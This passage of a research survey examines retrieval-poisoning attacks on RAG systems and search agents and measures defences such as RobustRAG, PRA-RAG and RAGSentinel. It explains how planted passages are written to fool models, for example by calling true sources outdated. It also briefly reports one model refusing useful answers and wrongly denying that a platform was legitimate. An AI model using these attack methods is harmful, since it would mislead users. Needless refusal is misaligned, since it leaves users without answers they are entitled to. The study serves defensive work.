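- Training with mixed passages adds both helpful and unhelpful ones. The model always learns to give the true answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. All columns but the last use ten unhelpful passages. Refusal F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for refusing the questions it doesn't know without refusing others. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

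Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence score, and yᵢ is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Training | Over-refusal | Refusal F1 | Brier score | Answered correctly | Answered correctly, one helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.325 | 11% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 0.58 | 0.408 | 8% | 79% |
| Unhelpful passages | 27.0% | 0.60 | 0.216 | 33% | 64% |
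| Mixed passages | 0% | 0 | 0.189 | 43% | 82% |

R-tuning improved refusal but made confidence less accurate. This is possible because a model can refuse many hard questions and still be overconfident in the answers it gives. The version trained on mixed passages never refused, but it had the best Brier score in the table. A model that never refuses can still be well calibrated if it gives its guesses low confidence. A wrong guess at a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and an outside rule could then withhold it.

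Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how training changed the models' use of passages. R-tuning taught the model to refuse but not to ignore unhelpful passages, so those passages still disrupted answers it knew. Training with unhelpful passages fixed much of that, but it also taught the model to rely on memory. Even with a helpful passage, the retrained model often refused questions it could not answer from memory, and its share of right answers fell from 86% to 64%.

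None of this training covers coherent false passages from an attacker. The unhelpful passages were real search results that lacked the answer, so the models learned to abstain when evidence was missing. A planted passage looks more like a helpful passage, which eliminated refusals in the untrained model.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a two-stage method that decides when to refuse from the model's uncertainty U. The method first checks whether the model is sure of its closed-book answer. It also looks at how the passages change that uncertainty:

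ΔU = U(with passages) − U(closed-book)

When given ten unhelpful passages, the version trained on such passages had an over-refusal rate of 17.6% with this method, down from 46.2% with a single threshold. The first check could protect answers that the model knows well. For other questions, a large fall in uncertainty suggests that the passages supplied the missing knowledge. A poisoned passage can produce the same fall, so the method would probably treat it as helpful.

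### Training stated confidence under noisy retrieval

*NOVA*, the study of stated confidence by Liu and colleagues, comes closer to the problem because its training examples do include false passages. It is also the name of the training method, which aims to make a model's stated confidence follow three rules:

- If the passages include false ones that contradict the true answer, the model should fall back on its closed-book answer and confidence.
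- If some passages are irrelevant, they should not change the answer or its confidence.
- If no passage helps, the model should again rely on its memory.

To make the training examples, Liu and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write false, unhelpful and irrelevant passages. They arranged the passages in groups of three. Some groups contained a true passage and at least one that contradicted it, some contained a true passage with harmless noise, and some had no useful passage.

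Each model then generated its own training data, without a stronger model to imitate, by writing 16 responses to every example. In each response, it judged each passage and the group as a whole, applied the rules, and gave an answer with a confidence score. Software discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules. For each question, it then kept the remaining response whose confidence best matched the outcome, ideally 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced 96,000 responses to a training set of 1,945.

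The next table gives averages over four sets of questions with the same kinds of generated passages. "Rules in prompt" means the untrained model received the three rules as instructions.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, rules in prompt | ECE, NOVA | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
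| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

NOVA improved both measures for every model. For Llama, putting the rules in the prompt without training achieved about two thirds of the reduction in ECE. Liu and colleagues trained other models on the same answers and confidence scores but left out the reasoning about passages. This worked much less well, so learning to judge the passages seems to matter.

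The gains carried over to ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, where Llama's average ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.193 with one retriever. Accuracy rose by one or two percentage points for three models and fell by about five for Llama. Even after training, every ECE in the table remains above 0.25, a level Liu and colleagues already call unsatisfactory.

In one example, Llama was asked for the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the true answer, Rigel VII, and two others named different planets. Before training, Llama chose one of the false answers with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict between the passages and lowered its confidence to 10%, which would be low enough for a confidence threshold to withhold the answer.

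This protection depends on disagreement between passages in the model's context. The first rule covers false passages in general, but in training, every group with a false passage also contained the true one, so the examples teach the model to recognise false passages by their conflict with others. There is no such conflict when an attacker fills the context with passages that agree on "Anne Archer", or in GRAB-RAG, where one passage is edited and the other four contain no answer. A NOVA-trained model might well classify either group as consistent and state high confidence.

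When all its passages were false, the untrained Llama model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.777. Its AUROC averaged 0.416, which means its right answers tended to have lower confidence than its wrong ones. With only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.273 and its AUROC was 0.738.

Even where NOVA works, an attacker could exploit it to make the system withhold a true answer. One contradictory passage could lower the model's confidence enough to do this, particularly if the model doesn't know the answer from memory. Withholding a true answer is usually less harmful than confidently giving a false one.

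Adding groups with only false passages to the training set would not fully solve the problem. On facts it doesn't remember, a model could only learn to doubt true and false passages alike. Applying a single reliability r to the whole collection has the same drawback.

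## Why verification and further search miss the error

If a model doesn't abstain, a developer can check its answer before the user sees it or let the model search for more evidence. A check does little to catch the error if it relies on the poisoned passage, and a model that already has a clear answer may not search further.

### What each check compares

The table applies four common checks to the song question after the retriever has returned the edited passage.

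| Check | What it compares | Result for "Anne Archer" |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer with the retrieved passages | Passes, because a passage names her |
| Citation | Each claim with the source cited for it | Passes, because the source exists and names her |
| Agreement between samples | The answer with other answers to the same prompt | Passes, because most runs copy the same name |
| Self-review | The answer with the model's own opinion of it | Usually passes, because the answer fits what the model has just read |

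In a groundedness check, a model typically splits the answer into claims and looks for a passage that supports each one. Here the check would even reject the truth. If the model ignored the edited passage and answered "Tami Lynn" from memory, no retrieved passage would support her name. (The entailment check in GRAB-RAG is different, because it tests the passages against the closed-book answer.)

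A citation check catches invented references and cited pages that don't contain the claim. The edited passage is a real document that names Anne Archer, so the citation is accurate. A user who follows the link will find the same false claim there.

With agreement between samples, every run reads the same poisoned passages, and in the test on Llama-3.1-8B the answers even became more alike.

Self-review has some value, but less than outside review. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted web pages that promoted particular products and services. For questions about consumer technology, each model then rated the credibility of its own answer from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini also rated these answers, seeing only the question and the answer.

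| Outcome of the attack | Answers | Model's rating of its own answer | Outside rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 669 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Succeeded | 189 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The models did rate their corrupted answers lower, but the outside reviewer's rating fell more than twice as far. Part of that gap may exist because the models that were easiest to fool supplied most of the 189 corrupted answers, while the outside reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini, was one of the hardest to fool. The reviewer could also look for warning signs such as a promotional tone, which a one-line answer naming a singer doesn't have.

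### Evidence the attacker does not control

How much a check reveals depends on how often right and wrong answers pass it:

odds of a right answer after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose a groundedness check passes 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, because the model invented most of the wrong ones itself. If 80% of answers are right, passing the check raises the odds that an answer is right from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, or 95%. Now suppose the wrong answers all come from poisoned passages, so they also pass 95% of the time. Passing then leaves the odds at 4 to 1, although the system may now label the answer as verified.

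A useful check therefore needs evidence that the attacker does not control, such as the model's memory, a reference work that outsiders can't edit, or a second search that returns independent sources. Only such evidence can make the check reject the false answer, "Anne Archer", more often than the correct one, "Tami Lynn".

*Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested search agents with planted documents that were true but answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Fact-checking these documents would not catch the error, because what they state is true. A verifier also has to check whether they answer the user's question.

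### Fact-checkers that retrieve their own evidence

Fact-checking systems ought to be harder to fool, since their task is to weigh a claim against evidence. Many are RAG systems that return a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", with a justification.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, attacked such systems by planting one to five passages per claim. The attacker first searches the web for the true evidence that the system will probably retrieve, then has a language model write a passage to counter it. A stand-in fact-checker reads the passage alongside some of the true evidence, and the model revises the passage until the stand-in gives the false verdict or the attempts run out.

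One false claim was that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. Passages that flatly denied Amsterdam is the capital failed. The passage that worked accepted that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but described The Hague as the de facto capital, so the stand-in model could accept the true evidence and still return the false verdict.

Wu and colleagues took 400 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean passages, 100 from each of four collections. They used GPT-4o as the stand-in, then tested the finished passages on 11 models. When they planted five passages and the system retrieved five, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average. When the system retrieved ten, at least half were genuine, and the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

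| Collection | 1 planted, 10 retrieved | 5 planted, 10 retrieved | 5 planted, 5 retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general knowledge) | 44% | 63% | 81% |
| HealthVer (Covid-19) | 21% | 59% | 78% |
| SciFact (science) | 48% | 82% | 95% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 40% | 67% | 81% |

Genuine passages clearly help, but less than one might expect, perhaps partly because a genuine passage often doesn't settle the claim by itself. When GPT-4o judged each passage alone and the system took a majority vote, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o judged many genuine passages to have "not enough information" when it read them alone, whereas each planted passage was written to settle the claim.

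The model's memory also offered some protection. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on a separate set of FEVER claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both from memory and from clean passages. It succeeded 98% of the time on claims for which GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" both times. This is consistent with the model needing evidence that the attacker doesn't control, although the two groups of claims may differ in other ways.

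The option to abstain did little to prevent errors. With five planted passages and five retrieved, GPT-4o gave the false verdict on 81 of 100 FEVER claims and answered "not enough information" on 10.

Asking for a justification doesn't expose the error either. In every successful attack, the justification stated the false verdict, though a few justifications did not support it. In one case, OpenAI's o1-mini returned "refuted" with an explanation that agreed with the genuine evidence. Comparing the verdict with the explanation would catch that mismatch, but would not catch the error when the explanation repeats the planted argument.

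Wu and colleagues also tested an agent built on GPT-4o that wrote its own search queries and could search repeatedly. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded 88% to 94% of the time, a higher rate than against the single-search system on three of the four collections. Each search returned only five passages, and the planted ones ranked highly for the agent's own queries, so searching again often returned more of the planted passages.

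The 11 models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### Agents that could have kept searching

In the ADMIT tests, planted passages could fill a whole page of search results. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, made it much easier for agents to get past planted material. They had a language model generate four invented worlds, each with its own news sites, blogs, research pages and conspiracy sites. Thousands of linked articles across these worlds covered invented laws, companies and events. The researchers dropped any question that a strong model could answer without searching, so agents had to rely on what they read.

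In the adversarial condition, one false article appeared at the top of the results for the agent's first search. All the true articles remained available, and the agent could make up to 100 rounds of searches and article requests. Its prompt included instructions to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible.

One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles give the true figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites an invented study, and attributes the lower figure to an earlier draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

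Six OpenAI models each answered 587 questions ten times in both conditions. Each table cell gives the standard result, then the result with the false article. Tool calls include searches and requests to read an article.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% / 18.2% | 6.45 / 6.61 | 0.298 / 0.641 |
| o3 | 48.4% / 16.7% | 3.88 / 4.23 | 0.192 / 0.479 |
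| o1 | 39.0% / 8.4% | 1.83 / 1.86 | 0.344 / 0.646 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% / 3.8% | 1.14 / 1.13 | 0.513 / 0.726 |
| o4-mini | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.243 / 0.244 |
| o1-mini | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.294 / 0.294 |

The two smallest models almost never searched, so the attack's effect can be judged only from the other four. All four lost most of their accuracy, but none searched much more than before the attack. A system that searches further when it meets a conflict needs the model to detect the conflict and act on it, which these models rarely did.

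The calibration errors also limit the models' average confidence. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. For GPT-5, that limit is 95% in the standard condition and 82% with the false article. For o3 it is 68% and 65%, for o1 it is 73% in both conditions, and for GPT-4o it is 79% and 76%. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, which seems likely with accuracy this low, these limits equal their average confidence. In that case, GPT-5's confidence fell by about 13 points with the false article, while its accuracy fell by 47.

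Shah and Ozgur attribute the failure to models trusting the top-ranked result too much. But they always put the false article at the top, so their test can't separate the effect of its rank from that of its content. The example article dismisses the true figure as outdated, a technique CorruptRAG also uses. Chen and colleagues did vary the rank, and found that moving three planted pages from the top of ten results to the middle or bottom made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Content may therefore matter more than rank.

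People did far better with the same search tools, scoring 98% in the standard condition and 93% with the false article. The sample was only 50 questions from one world, so their true accuracy with the false article could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 97%. An annotator who saw a question in both conditions might also have remembered the answer. The result is still good evidence that the questions are solvable, which is all Shah and Ozgur use it to show.

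### Newer search agents

The newest model in the Synthetic Web test is GPT-5, from August 2025. Several later tests use models from 2026, and the results vary greatly with the kind of question.

*DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 research tasks about invented business records. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No genuine document names the supplier, so an agent has to combine certificates, delivery schedules and arrival records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that named a different supplier.

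| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Right answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches when the false document was present, compared with 7.1 without it. It retrieved at least one genuine record in every task, but found a complete set in only 16 tasks, down from 45. An agent that finds a ready-made answer apparently has less reason to keep searching. This is worse than in the Synthetic Web, where search counts stayed flat. A safeguard that treats a long search as a sign of difficulty would rate these tasks as easier with the false document than without it.

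The researchers then varied the GPT-5.4 test to see what would restore the right answers. The first row below comes from a single run, so it differs slightly from the averages above.

| Change to the test | Right answers out of 100 | Right answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
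| One true document that states the answer outright | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied without searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.4 can usually reject the false document when it has all the records in front of it, so most of the failure comes from stopping its search too early. Stating the truth outright also helped a great deal, so much of the false document's advantage is that it is easy to use. But the model still failed 29 of the 81 tasks it had previously solved, even with a plain true statement available.

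A builder would most likely add the general instruction, but it left most of the damage in place. The instruction about summaries worked much better, but the researchers wrote it knowing that the false document would be a summary. An attacker who knew of that instruction could plant a false record instead.

The tests by Chen and colleagues look far more encouraging for some models. They asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, legal matters and consumer technology, with planted pages among ten search results. Averaged over six forms of attack, the success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These averages include several forms that almost never worked, such as text hidden in a page. When three seemingly independent pages recommended the same product, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 73% of the time.

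The number of searches did not explain which models resisted the planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 but had a success rate of 9.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied on what they already knew. Claude often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages.

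Another experiment supports the explanation about prior knowledge. The researchers asked models for add-ons that an AI agent could install, and planted three pages recommending an invented one. GPT-5.4-mini had no prior knowledge to compare the pages with, and it accepted the invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none, but it was also too cautious when there was no attack. It gave no useful answer to ten similar questions about one agent platform, and in eight cases it denied that the platform or its add-ons were legitimate.

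Prior knowledge may also explain much of the gap between this test and DRNOISE. A model's training data includes information about health insurance and antivirus software, but nothing about the delivery records of an invented supplier. Companies often use RAG for questions like those about the supplier, because the answers are in private documents that no model was trained on.

The effect of planted evidence depends heavily on the test. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), a single fabricated document among ten search results led to acceptance of the false claim 88.1% of the time, and five or more raised this to at least 98.0%. In *Lazy Grounding*, Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 percentage points on a benchmark where another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, lost 17.3. Planted snippets appeared in all 100 runs for both agents, but Gemini opened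 a planted document in 2 of them and Tongyi in 74. The same Gemini model was the easiest to fool in Chen and colleagues' test, so a model that resists one kind of misleading evidence may not resist another.

### Four system designs with the same model

Part of the difference between these results comes from how each system uses its model. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, held the model constant, using GPT-5-mini throughout, and compared four designs:

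- **Single search** retrieves ten passages and answers once.
- **The searching agent** can search again and open documents before it answers.
- **Debate** gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies argue over several rounds, and a further copy combines their views.
- **Recursive reading** collects every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600, and has the model write code to search and compare them.

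Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which ordinary retrieval found a passage with the right answer. The attack planted one passage per question, written in the style of CorruptRAG.

In the table, the attack success rate covers only the questions that each design answered correctly without poison. The other columns cover all 921 questions. The share of wrong answers comes from Korn's counts of incorrect responses, and the share of right answers is the remainder.

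| Design | Attack success rate | Right | Wrong | Hedged between answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 81.9% | 16.5% | 72.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Searching agent | 43.8% | 51.5% | 29.3% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Debate | 45.5% | 26.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% | 19.4% |
| Recursive reading | 24.4% | 69.1% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The attack success rates for single search and recursive reading differ by nearly 58 percentage points. But Korn counts an attack as successful if the response contains the target answer and doesn't settle on the right one, so a response that offers both "Tami Lynn" and "Anne Archer" counts as a success. This matters most for debate, where only 14 responses were plainly wrong, so nearly all the attack's successes must be hedged answers.

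Debate therefore avoided confident errors mainly by not committing to an answer. Even without an attack, it hedged or failed to answer 41.4% of the time and was right on only 56.6% of questions, compared with about 92% for the other three designs. Korn's version differs from the original debate system, which performed better, so the implementation may partly explain the poor results.

When the searching agent and recursive reading resisted the attack, they mostly gave right answers. The two designs gave almost the same share of plainly wrong answers, and recursive reading has the lower attack success rate largely because it seldom hedged. Recursive reading answers more questions correctly, but the two are about equally likely to mislead a user who treats a hedged answer as a warning.

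Recursive reading also had far more genuine text to work with, and Korn can't tell how much of its success came from that rather than from comparing passages. Recursive reading took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, against 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for single search. Even with one poisoned passage among about 2,600, the attack succeeded on nearly a quarter of the questions that recursive reading could otherwise answer.

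Further searching helped in Korn's test but not in Wu and colleagues'. A likely reason is that Korn planted only one passage and used questions whose genuine answers were easy to retrieve, so another search could add true evidence but no new poisoned passages. Wu and colleagues, however, planted five passages that could fill every page of results.

The searching agent's resistance also depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the passage. When it retrieved a plain false passage that did not call other sources outdated, the attack succeeded only 14.9% of the time. Korn checked the agent's wrong answers under the stronger attack for three phrases typical of that attack, including "outdated" and "latest data". At least one of the phrases appeared in 63% of those answers, compared with 34% for single search. A user who reads the agent's explanation to decide whether to trust the answer may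 therefore be reading the attacker's argument.

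## Answering from each passage separately and combining the answers

When a model reads all its passages together, one planted passage can change how it reads the others. CorruptRAG, for example, makes the genuine passages look outdated. Isolation removes that influence by having the model answer the question from each passage alone before the system combines the answers. The model still answers "Anne Archer" from a passage that names her, but that passage can't affect its answer from a passage that names Tami Lynn.

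Isolation also makes agreement between answers more informative. If ten answers are sampled from the same prompt, a poisoned passage in that prompt can influence all of them, but if each answer is generated from a different passage, it can influence only one. Tran and colleagues class isolation as a passive defence, meaning one intended to limit the damage if poisoned passages reach the model.

### How RobustRAG combines answers

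*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind called RobustRAG. It retrieves ten passages by default and has the model answer from each one, allowing "I don't know" as a reply. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Tami Lynn" and "The singer was Tami Lynn", so RobustRAG offers two other methods for them.

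The keyword method discards the "I don't know" replies, extracts names and other informative words from the rest, and counts how many replies contain each one. Words that reach a threshold go back to the model, which answers from those words alone, without any passages. The threshold is

μ = min(α·n, β)

where n is the number of replies that gave an answer. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, a name needs two replies, so a single planted passage can't get "Anne Archer" onto the list. If only five do, one reply is enough, and the model sees both singers in an alphabetical list without the counts. If the edited passage is the only one that produces an answer, as in GRAB-RAG's misleading condition, hers is the only name on the list.

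The decoding method chooses one token at a time by adding up the next-token probabilities that the model gives for each passage, leaving out passages that seem to contain no answer, and picking the token with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage adds at most 1 to the total for "Anne". If the top token leads by no more than a margin η, the system uses the token that the model would choose with no passages at all. This fallback matters mainly for long texts, since Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers.

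### What the certificate promises

RobustRAG comes with a certificate, a proof that the answer to a particular question stays correct whatever the attacker writes in a limited number of passages. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can place those passages at any rank.

For the keyword method, the researchers start from the clean passages that would remain after the attack. They identify which words will always reach the threshold, which never can, and which the attacker could push over it. Then they run the model on every combination of these borderline words and certify the question only if every response contains the right answer. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that pass.

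The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages from Google Search and 100 questions from each set. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news. The last two columns show results under a PoisonedRAG-style attack with one planted passage.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 61% | None | 9% | 76% |
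| | Keyword | 64% | 34% | 64% | 11% |
| | Decoding | 61% | 31% | 60% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 57% | None | 33% | 38% |
| | Keyword | 56% | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| | Decoding | 53% | 36% | 51% | 5% |

The attack hardly changed RobustRAG's accuracy. The certified figures are much lower, and the true worst case lies between them and the accuracy measured under attack. A better attack could do more harm, but the certificate is conservative, since it fails automatically when there are too many borderline words to check. On multiple-choice questions, where a plain vote is enough, the same model had a certified accuracy of 69% and an ordinary accuracy of 78%. Much of the gap for free text therefore probably comes from the difficulty of combining the answers.

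Computing this certificate requires the right answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so a running system can't show it to users. It measures the method's performance on a test set and can't be used to flag doubtful answers.

When there was no attack, the defense reduced accuracy only slightly for Llama but more for GPT-3.5, which fell from 65.4% to 56.4% on RealtimeQA with the keyword method. All three models that Xiang and colleagues tested date from 2023.

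### How large a lead has to be

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a plain vote in which the most common answer wins. Let a be the number of passages that lead the model to the right answer and b the number that lead it to the runner-up. Now suppose an attacker replaces k′ of the passages. The most that each replacement can do is take a vote from the right answer and give it to the runner-up, so each one reduces the lead by two:

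(a − k′) − (b + k′) = (a − b) − 2k′

The right answer is certain to win if a − b > 2k′. Suppose that, of ten passages, six give the right answer, "Tami Lynn", one gives "Anne Archer" and three give no answer. The lead, a − b, is 5. This is more than 4, so the right answer still wins if two passages are replaced, but it is less than 6, so the right answer can lose if three are. The table shows the worst case for each number of replacements, and the text below explains its last column.

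| Passages replaced | Tami Lynn | Anne Archer | Plain vote | Vote requiring a lead above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | Tami Lynn | Tami Lynn |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Tami Lynn | Abstains |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Tami Lynn | Abstains |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Anne Archer | Abstains |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | Anne Archer | Abstains |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | Anne Archer | Anne Archer |

An attacker who can only add passages has less control, because the new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore count votes only among the k − k′ passages that would remain, and require a lead of more than k′ votes. If an attacker plants three passages, "Tami Lynn" still wins 6 to 4 when the three they push out contain no answer, but loses 4 to 3 when all three name her.

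Certified accuracy also differed between adding and replacing passages. On multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B, it was 71% against one added passage and 59% against one replaced passage.

### A narrow lead as a reason to abstain

A running system has only the votes after any attack, but the same arithmetic can be applied to them. If an attacker has replaced at most k′ passages, an answer that leads by more than 2k′ votes must also have won before the attack. A builder could choose a k′ and have the system abstain whenever the lead is 2k′ or less.

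The last column of the table shows this rule with k′ = 2. The attacker now needs five passages instead of three to make the system answer "Anne Archer". The rule would also catch the single edited passage among four without an answer, because a lead of one is too small even for k′ = 1. But the system also loses some right answers, including those in the rows with one and two replacements.

A rule that guards against a single replaced passage would withhold many answers even when there is no attack. Zhang and colleagues found that, for most of the questions they checked from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the answer. The correct answer to those questions leads by at most two passages, so the rule would withhold it for most of them. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones also contain the answer.

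No published study appears to have tested whether abstaining when the leading answer wins by a narrow vote helps against poisoned passages. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a system that withholds an answer if the votes for it have a total weight below 1.0, but it makes no claim about how much this helps and doesn't involve an attacker. Setiawan's entailment check also examines passages one at a time, but it doesn't count votes. The test would be easy to run, since RobustRAG's multiple-choice version already counts the votes.

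Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), panels of models answered medical exam questions, and 100 of the 746 votes that were unanimous from the start were wrong. These errors occurred without any planted text, and no vote threshold could have caught them.

### Choosing passages that agree

Some later defences use agreement between answers to choose passages, then give the chosen passages to the model together. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gets an answer from each passage alone and has a separate model test every pair of answers for contradiction. It keeps a large set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, favouring highly ranked passages, and the model answers from that set.

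Preferring higher-ranked passages could help an attacker. Xiang and colleagues don't treat rank as evidence of reliability because attackers can manipulate it, as PoisonedRAG does by repeating the question in the poisoned passage.

All of these methods assume an honest majority, meaning that the retriever returns more genuine evidence than poisoned evidence. They differ in what must be in the majority.

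### PRA-RAG and the combined meaning

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages using embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and gives each group a vector by joining its passages' embeddings. It then measures the angle between every pair of these vectors and picks the group for which more than half of all the groups fall within the smallest angle. It averages the embeddings of the three chosen passages, giving more weight to those most similar to the question. The model answers from this average instead of the original text. For commercial models that accept only text, Llama-3-8B first turns the average back into words.

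The assumption is that more than half of the groups contain no poison. For K passages, groups of n and ε poisoned passages, this means

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C counts the possible groups. With one poisoned passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, and the condition fails even though three quarters of the passages are genuine.

When the condition holds, the guarantee limits how far the attack can turn the vector of the chosen group. In practice, the limit is three times the angular radius of a ball wide enough to hold a majority of clean groups. Under PoisonedRAG, the average limit ranged from 0.93 to 1.91 radians (53 to 109 degrees) across six models and three sets of questions. That is very loose, because two vectors 90 degrees apart normally have no similarity. Limiting the change in meaning also doesn't prevent a change in the answer, since replacing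 "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" would probably move a passage's embedding by much less than 53 degrees.

Tan and colleagues show that the chosen group is clean by further assuming that groups with a poisoned passage lie clearly apart from a tight cluster of clean groups. They state this assumption in an appendix. A well-made edit to a genuine passage is the poison most likely to break it.

The method did better in tests than its guarantee suggests. CorruptRAG succeeded between 0% and 6% of the time against all six models, including GPT-5-mini. When four of the twenty passages were poisoned, slightly fewer than half of the groups of three had no poisoned passages, but PoisonedRAG still succeeded at most 2% of the time against Mistral-7B.

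### RAGSentinel and outlying passages

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes suspicious passages before they reach the model. A separate encoder processes the question alone and then with each passage in turn. The difference between the two internal states is the shift that the passage causes. RAGSentinel subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic that all the passages share. It then finds the geometric median of what remains, a central point that a minority of extreme values can't move far. A passage counts as an outlier if its remaining shift points away from this centre and from its nearest neighbours. The model answers from the passages closest to the consensus, which make up at most half of those retrieved.

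The proof makes three assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.
- The genuine passages produce similar shifts.
- Every poisoned passage is separated from every genuine one.

If the separation is large enough, the context that reaches the model contains no poison at all. This guarantee is stronger than PRA-RAG's, but its conditions are strict. Subtracting the average makes all the shifts sum to zero, which ties the centre of the genuine passages to the position of the poisoned ones. For the proof to apply with one poisoned passage among ten, the poisoned passage's distance from the centre of the genuine passages must be more than 12.5 times the largest distance between any two genuine passages. Search results vary a good deal, and some lack the answer, so real cases will rarely meet this requirement. Quan and colleagues say they don't claim that every false document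 is separated in this way.

The case for RAGSentinel therefore rests on its test results. With one poisoned passage among ten, the attack success rate was at most 11% across three small models, three sets of questions and three attacks. With two poisoned passages, the rate stayed below 14% in tests on Mistral-7B. Attackers who knew the method and picked the best of 50 candidate passages raised the rate only slightly, for instance from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. The tests didn't include CorruptRAG or AuthChain, whose single passages are more persuasive than PoisonedRAG's.

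The filter also removes useful passages. Without an attack, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO.

### Results against RobustRAG

Both newer papers also tested RobustRAG, and Tan and colleagues used the keyword method. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B with one PoisonedRAG passage among eight (Tan and colleagues) or ten (Quan and colleagues). Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, accuracy under attack, and the attack success rate.

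| Tested by | Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | None | 61% / 26% / 46% | 55% / 17% / 48% |
| | RobustRAG | 67% / 66% / 9% | 57% / 56% / 24% |
| | PRA-RAG | 60% / 62% / 1% | 49% / 37% / 3% |
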